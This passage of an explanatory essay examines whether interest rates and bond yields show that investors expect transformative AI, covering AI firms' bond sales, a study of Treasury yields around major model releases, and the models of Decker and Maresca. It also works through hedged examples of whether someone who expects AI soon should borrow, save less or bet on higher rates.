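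Interest rates also depend on how much governments and companies borrow. By mid-August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The American government was on course to borrow $1.9 trillion, about 6% of national income. Investors also expected central banks to raise interest rates, and those banks were no longer buying bonds in large amounts.

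The AI companies borrow to build data centres because they expect customers to pay for computing. This is a belief about AI, but it differs from the one in the formula, because managers can hold it without expecting the whole economy to grow by 10% a year or everyone to die.

Short-term movements are even harder to interpret. The ten-year real yield jumped from 2.66% to 2.91% between 9 and 13 November. *US-Anleihen* (2026) attributes the rise to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates further. But the AI Futures Project also brought its forecast forward on 10 November, so the timing could easily suggest a connection to AI.

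Halperin still thought markets disagreed with Silicon Valley when Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) was recorded on 31 March. He called a thirty-year real rate of 2.75% the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He said growth of 10% or more would certainly push rates up a lot, while even an astounding 5% would be hard to detect. He also thinks full automation could bring a rapid acceleration in the long run. His reading of markets rules out confident forecasts of explosive growth soon but leaves room for an AI boom like the internet boom of the late 1990s.

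### Bond yields around model releases

Another way to test whether bond prices reflect expectations about AI is to see how they move when AI news arrives. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. An earlier version of the study circulated as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025).

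Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall began two or three weeks before the release date, possibly because outside testers already had some of the models. To test whether this was chance, the researchers picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found changes as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side. Over 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

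The results became clearer when they separated encouraging releases from discouraging ones. After 17 of the releases, Metaculus users expected general AI sooner than before, and after the other 13 they expected it later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. The result doesn't depend on any single release, but it loses statistical significance when some combinations of two or three dates are omitted. GPT-4's date is hard to interpret because OpenAI released the model four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi had already reported in 2025 that yields fell around the releases of 2023 and 2024, the only ones they had then. Yields also fell around the encouraging releases of the following year.

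According to the interest-rate formula, yields should have risen. With γ at 2, the average fall would mean that each release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. The second adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9% in 2022, when long-term real rates were only 1.6%. Under the formula, that is possible only if the combined contribution of impatience and growth was negative.

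The researchers could also check whether the falls came entirely from people worrying less about extinction. If AI made money useless, ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would both become useless, so a change in that risk alone should leave their relative price unchanged. The relative price did change for bonds of nine years or longer, so investors must also have been revising something else, perhaps their expectations of inflation.

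There are several other explanations. Good news about AI may make shareholders richer, and rich people save a larger share of what they have, some of it in safe bonds. Faster growth would also raise US tax revenue and make government debt safer, but the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no clear pattern around the releases. The study is decent evidence that investors take AI seriously enough for it to affect government bonds, but it also suggests that they don't respond in the simple way the formula predicts.

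### How growth might leave rates low

In the formula, growth raises interest rates because an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. Nicholas Decker questions this step in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which Marginal Revolution excerpted in January 2025. Growth brings better products as well as more of the old ones, and people may want to save more if a dollar will buy something much better later. Suppose AI invents a treatment in 2035 that adds twenty healthy years and costs $200,000. Someone who expected this would have a strong reason to save now, even if they also expected to be richer.

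Chow and his co-authors accept that new goods could keep money valuable in this way. They also note that people who care only about how much they have compared with others would gain nothing from growth that everyone shares. Neither exception affects the last term of the formula, because people who have died can't buy new goods or compare their wealth with anyone else's.

A second objection is that growth may not reach the people who buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe real rate falls almost to zero. The safe rate falls because workers who own few shares expect to lose income and want safe savings. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 percentage points to over 20. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under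 Transformative AI Expectations*, rates instead rose sharply as households competed for capital.

The forum post answered part of this objection in advance. It argued that rich investors count for more in bond markets than poor ones, so rates should rise even if only the rich expect to gain. It also argued that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting most people. The first argument is weaker if rich investors keep most of their wealth in shares and leave safe bonds to others. The second may be true of 30% growth but is less convincing at 5% or 10%.

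Expected disasters also push interest rates down if people think they will survive them, because they save to get through them. The Indian doctor who is saving for years of unemployment therefore helps keep rates low, despite expecting an early death. If many believers behave like the doctor, low rates can't show that believers are rare.

### Should a believer borrow?

Chow and his co-authors suggested that readers who still expected AI soon could act on that view instead of deferring to the market. If interest rates are too low, they can borrow cheaply and spend the money on something useful now, such as AI safety research. They can also bet that rates will rise.

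Suppose a homeowner can borrow $100,000 for thirty years at a fixed rate of 5% above inflation. Without transformative AI, she would pay about $6,500 a year, or $195,000 in total. But if she thinks AI has a 7% chance each year of making debts irrelevant, she should expect to make only about 12 of the 30 payments, or $77,000 in total. She would expect to repay less than she borrowed at any rate below about 7.5% above inflation.

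Few people can borrow on such terms. Banks lend against wages and houses, and they won't accept expected wealth from AI as security. A student with no wage or house might have to pay 15% above inflation. At that rate, even someone who shares the homeowner's forecast should expect to repay more than they borrowed.

The loan also needs a fixed rate. If other people came to share her forecast, interest rates would rise, and so would the payments on a variable-rate loan. On a debt of $300,000, the yearly interest would go from $9,000 at 3% to $33,000 at 11%. A borrower with a fixed rate would gain, because she could earn 11% on spare cash in the bank while still paying 3% on the loan. In many countries lenders fix the rate for only a few years, which may not be long enough.

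Falling prices would also be a problem for borrowers. Most household loans aren't adjusted for inflation, so if AI made prices fall by 3% a year, a loan at 6% would have a real interest rate of about 9%. Repaying it would be hardest for someone whose wages were also falling.

The average of 12 payments also hides when she would have to make them. Take the saver who gave a 20% chance to an ordinary world, 13% to losing their wages to AI without compensation, and the rest to extinction or shared abundance. Suppose they borrow $1 now and owe $2 in twenty years, which is about 3.5% a year. There is a 67% chance that they will never have to worry about the debt. In an ordinary world, each dollar they repay costs them as much as a dollar is worth now. If a dollar is worth v times as much to them after they have lost their wages, borrowing is worthwhile only if

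(0.20 × 2) + (0.13 × 2 × v) is less than 1,

which means that v has to be below about 2.3. For a person with a γ of 3, v reaches that level once losing their wages would cut their spending by about a quarter. Someone with a γ of 1 could accept a cut of more than half. Job loss before abundance is therefore a sound reason for a cautious believer to refuse a loan that they will probably never have to repay. Bankruptcy would limit the damage, but it could cost them their home and their access to credit just when they needed both.

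How borrowers use the money also matters. Someone who borrows for a holiday has nothing to sell to repay the debt. AI shares can be sold, but they may be worth less than the debt if AI disappoints, which is when the borrower would have to repay it. Borrowing to donate may do more good than donating later, but the donor's family carries the risk if the forecast is wrong.

Most believers can bring spending forward more cheaply by saving less. Banks charge more for loans than they pay on deposits, so it makes little sense to take out a personal loan while putting extra, unmatched money into savings. Rearranging the formula shows how far to go:

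yearly growth in planned spending = (interest rate − impatience − yearly chance that money becomes useless) ÷ γ.

With a 3% return, 1% impatience and a 7% yearly chance, the numerator is −5%. A person with a γ of 1 should plan to cut spending by 5% a year for as long as the world stays ordinary. With a γ of 3, the cut is 1.7% a year, or about 15% after ten years. That change is noticeable, but a cautious person with a salary could make it without borrowing.

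An even easier option for homeowners who already have a cheap fixed-rate mortgage is not to pay it off early. They keep the cash for a period without work, and they have lost nothing if AI makes the debt irrelevant.

Betting on higher rates has worked well since 2022, though probably not because of AI. Suppose someone bought an inflation-protected bond at the end of that year that yielded 1.6% and made a single payment after thirty years. At a yield of 3.2% today, it would have lost about 29% of its value after inflation. Investors could have profited by betting against such bonds, or escaped the loss by not owning them. As with put options, a believer profits from the bet only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Deficits and the Federal Reserve can also raise rates, so a profit doesn't show that the believer was right about AI.

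### Disagreeing with the market

Interest rates are evidence about whether a forecast of transformative AI is true, and people who believe the forecast should take them into account. Investors have a great deal of money at stake, and if most of them thought extinction or shared abundance was likely by 2035, ten-year bonds would almost certainly pay far more than 3%. Someone who is confident of either outcome should be able to say what those investors have missed. It is harder to argue now than in 2022 that they haven't been paying attention to AI, because AI companies have become some of the world's largest borrowers.

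People can sincerely expect transformative AI soon even though investors don't, just as a shareholder can think a company is worth twice its price. Low interest rates do affect what these people should do, because they make debt cheaper and saving less rewarding. Critics can reasonably ask whether believers have responded, for example by choosing a fixed rate or saving a little less. But refusing to borrow doesn't show that a believer's forecast is insincere, because most of the obstacles to borrowing would remain if the forecast were correct.

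The exception is someone who claims to be almost certain that money will soon be useless. Suppose a person with a secure job is 95% sure this will happen within ten years, and could borrow at 5% above inflation and repay it all at the end. They would owe $1.63 for each dollar borrowed, but with only a 5% chance of having to pay it. Even if a dollar were then worth five times as much to them as now, the expected cost would be about 41 cents. Unless they dislike debt intensely or think it wrong to borrow money they don't expect to repay, refusing the loan is hard to reconcile with their forecast. Few forecasters claim anything so strong. Dario Amodei's 90% is the chance that his country of geniuses will exist within ten years, and he could be right about that and still have to repay his debts.
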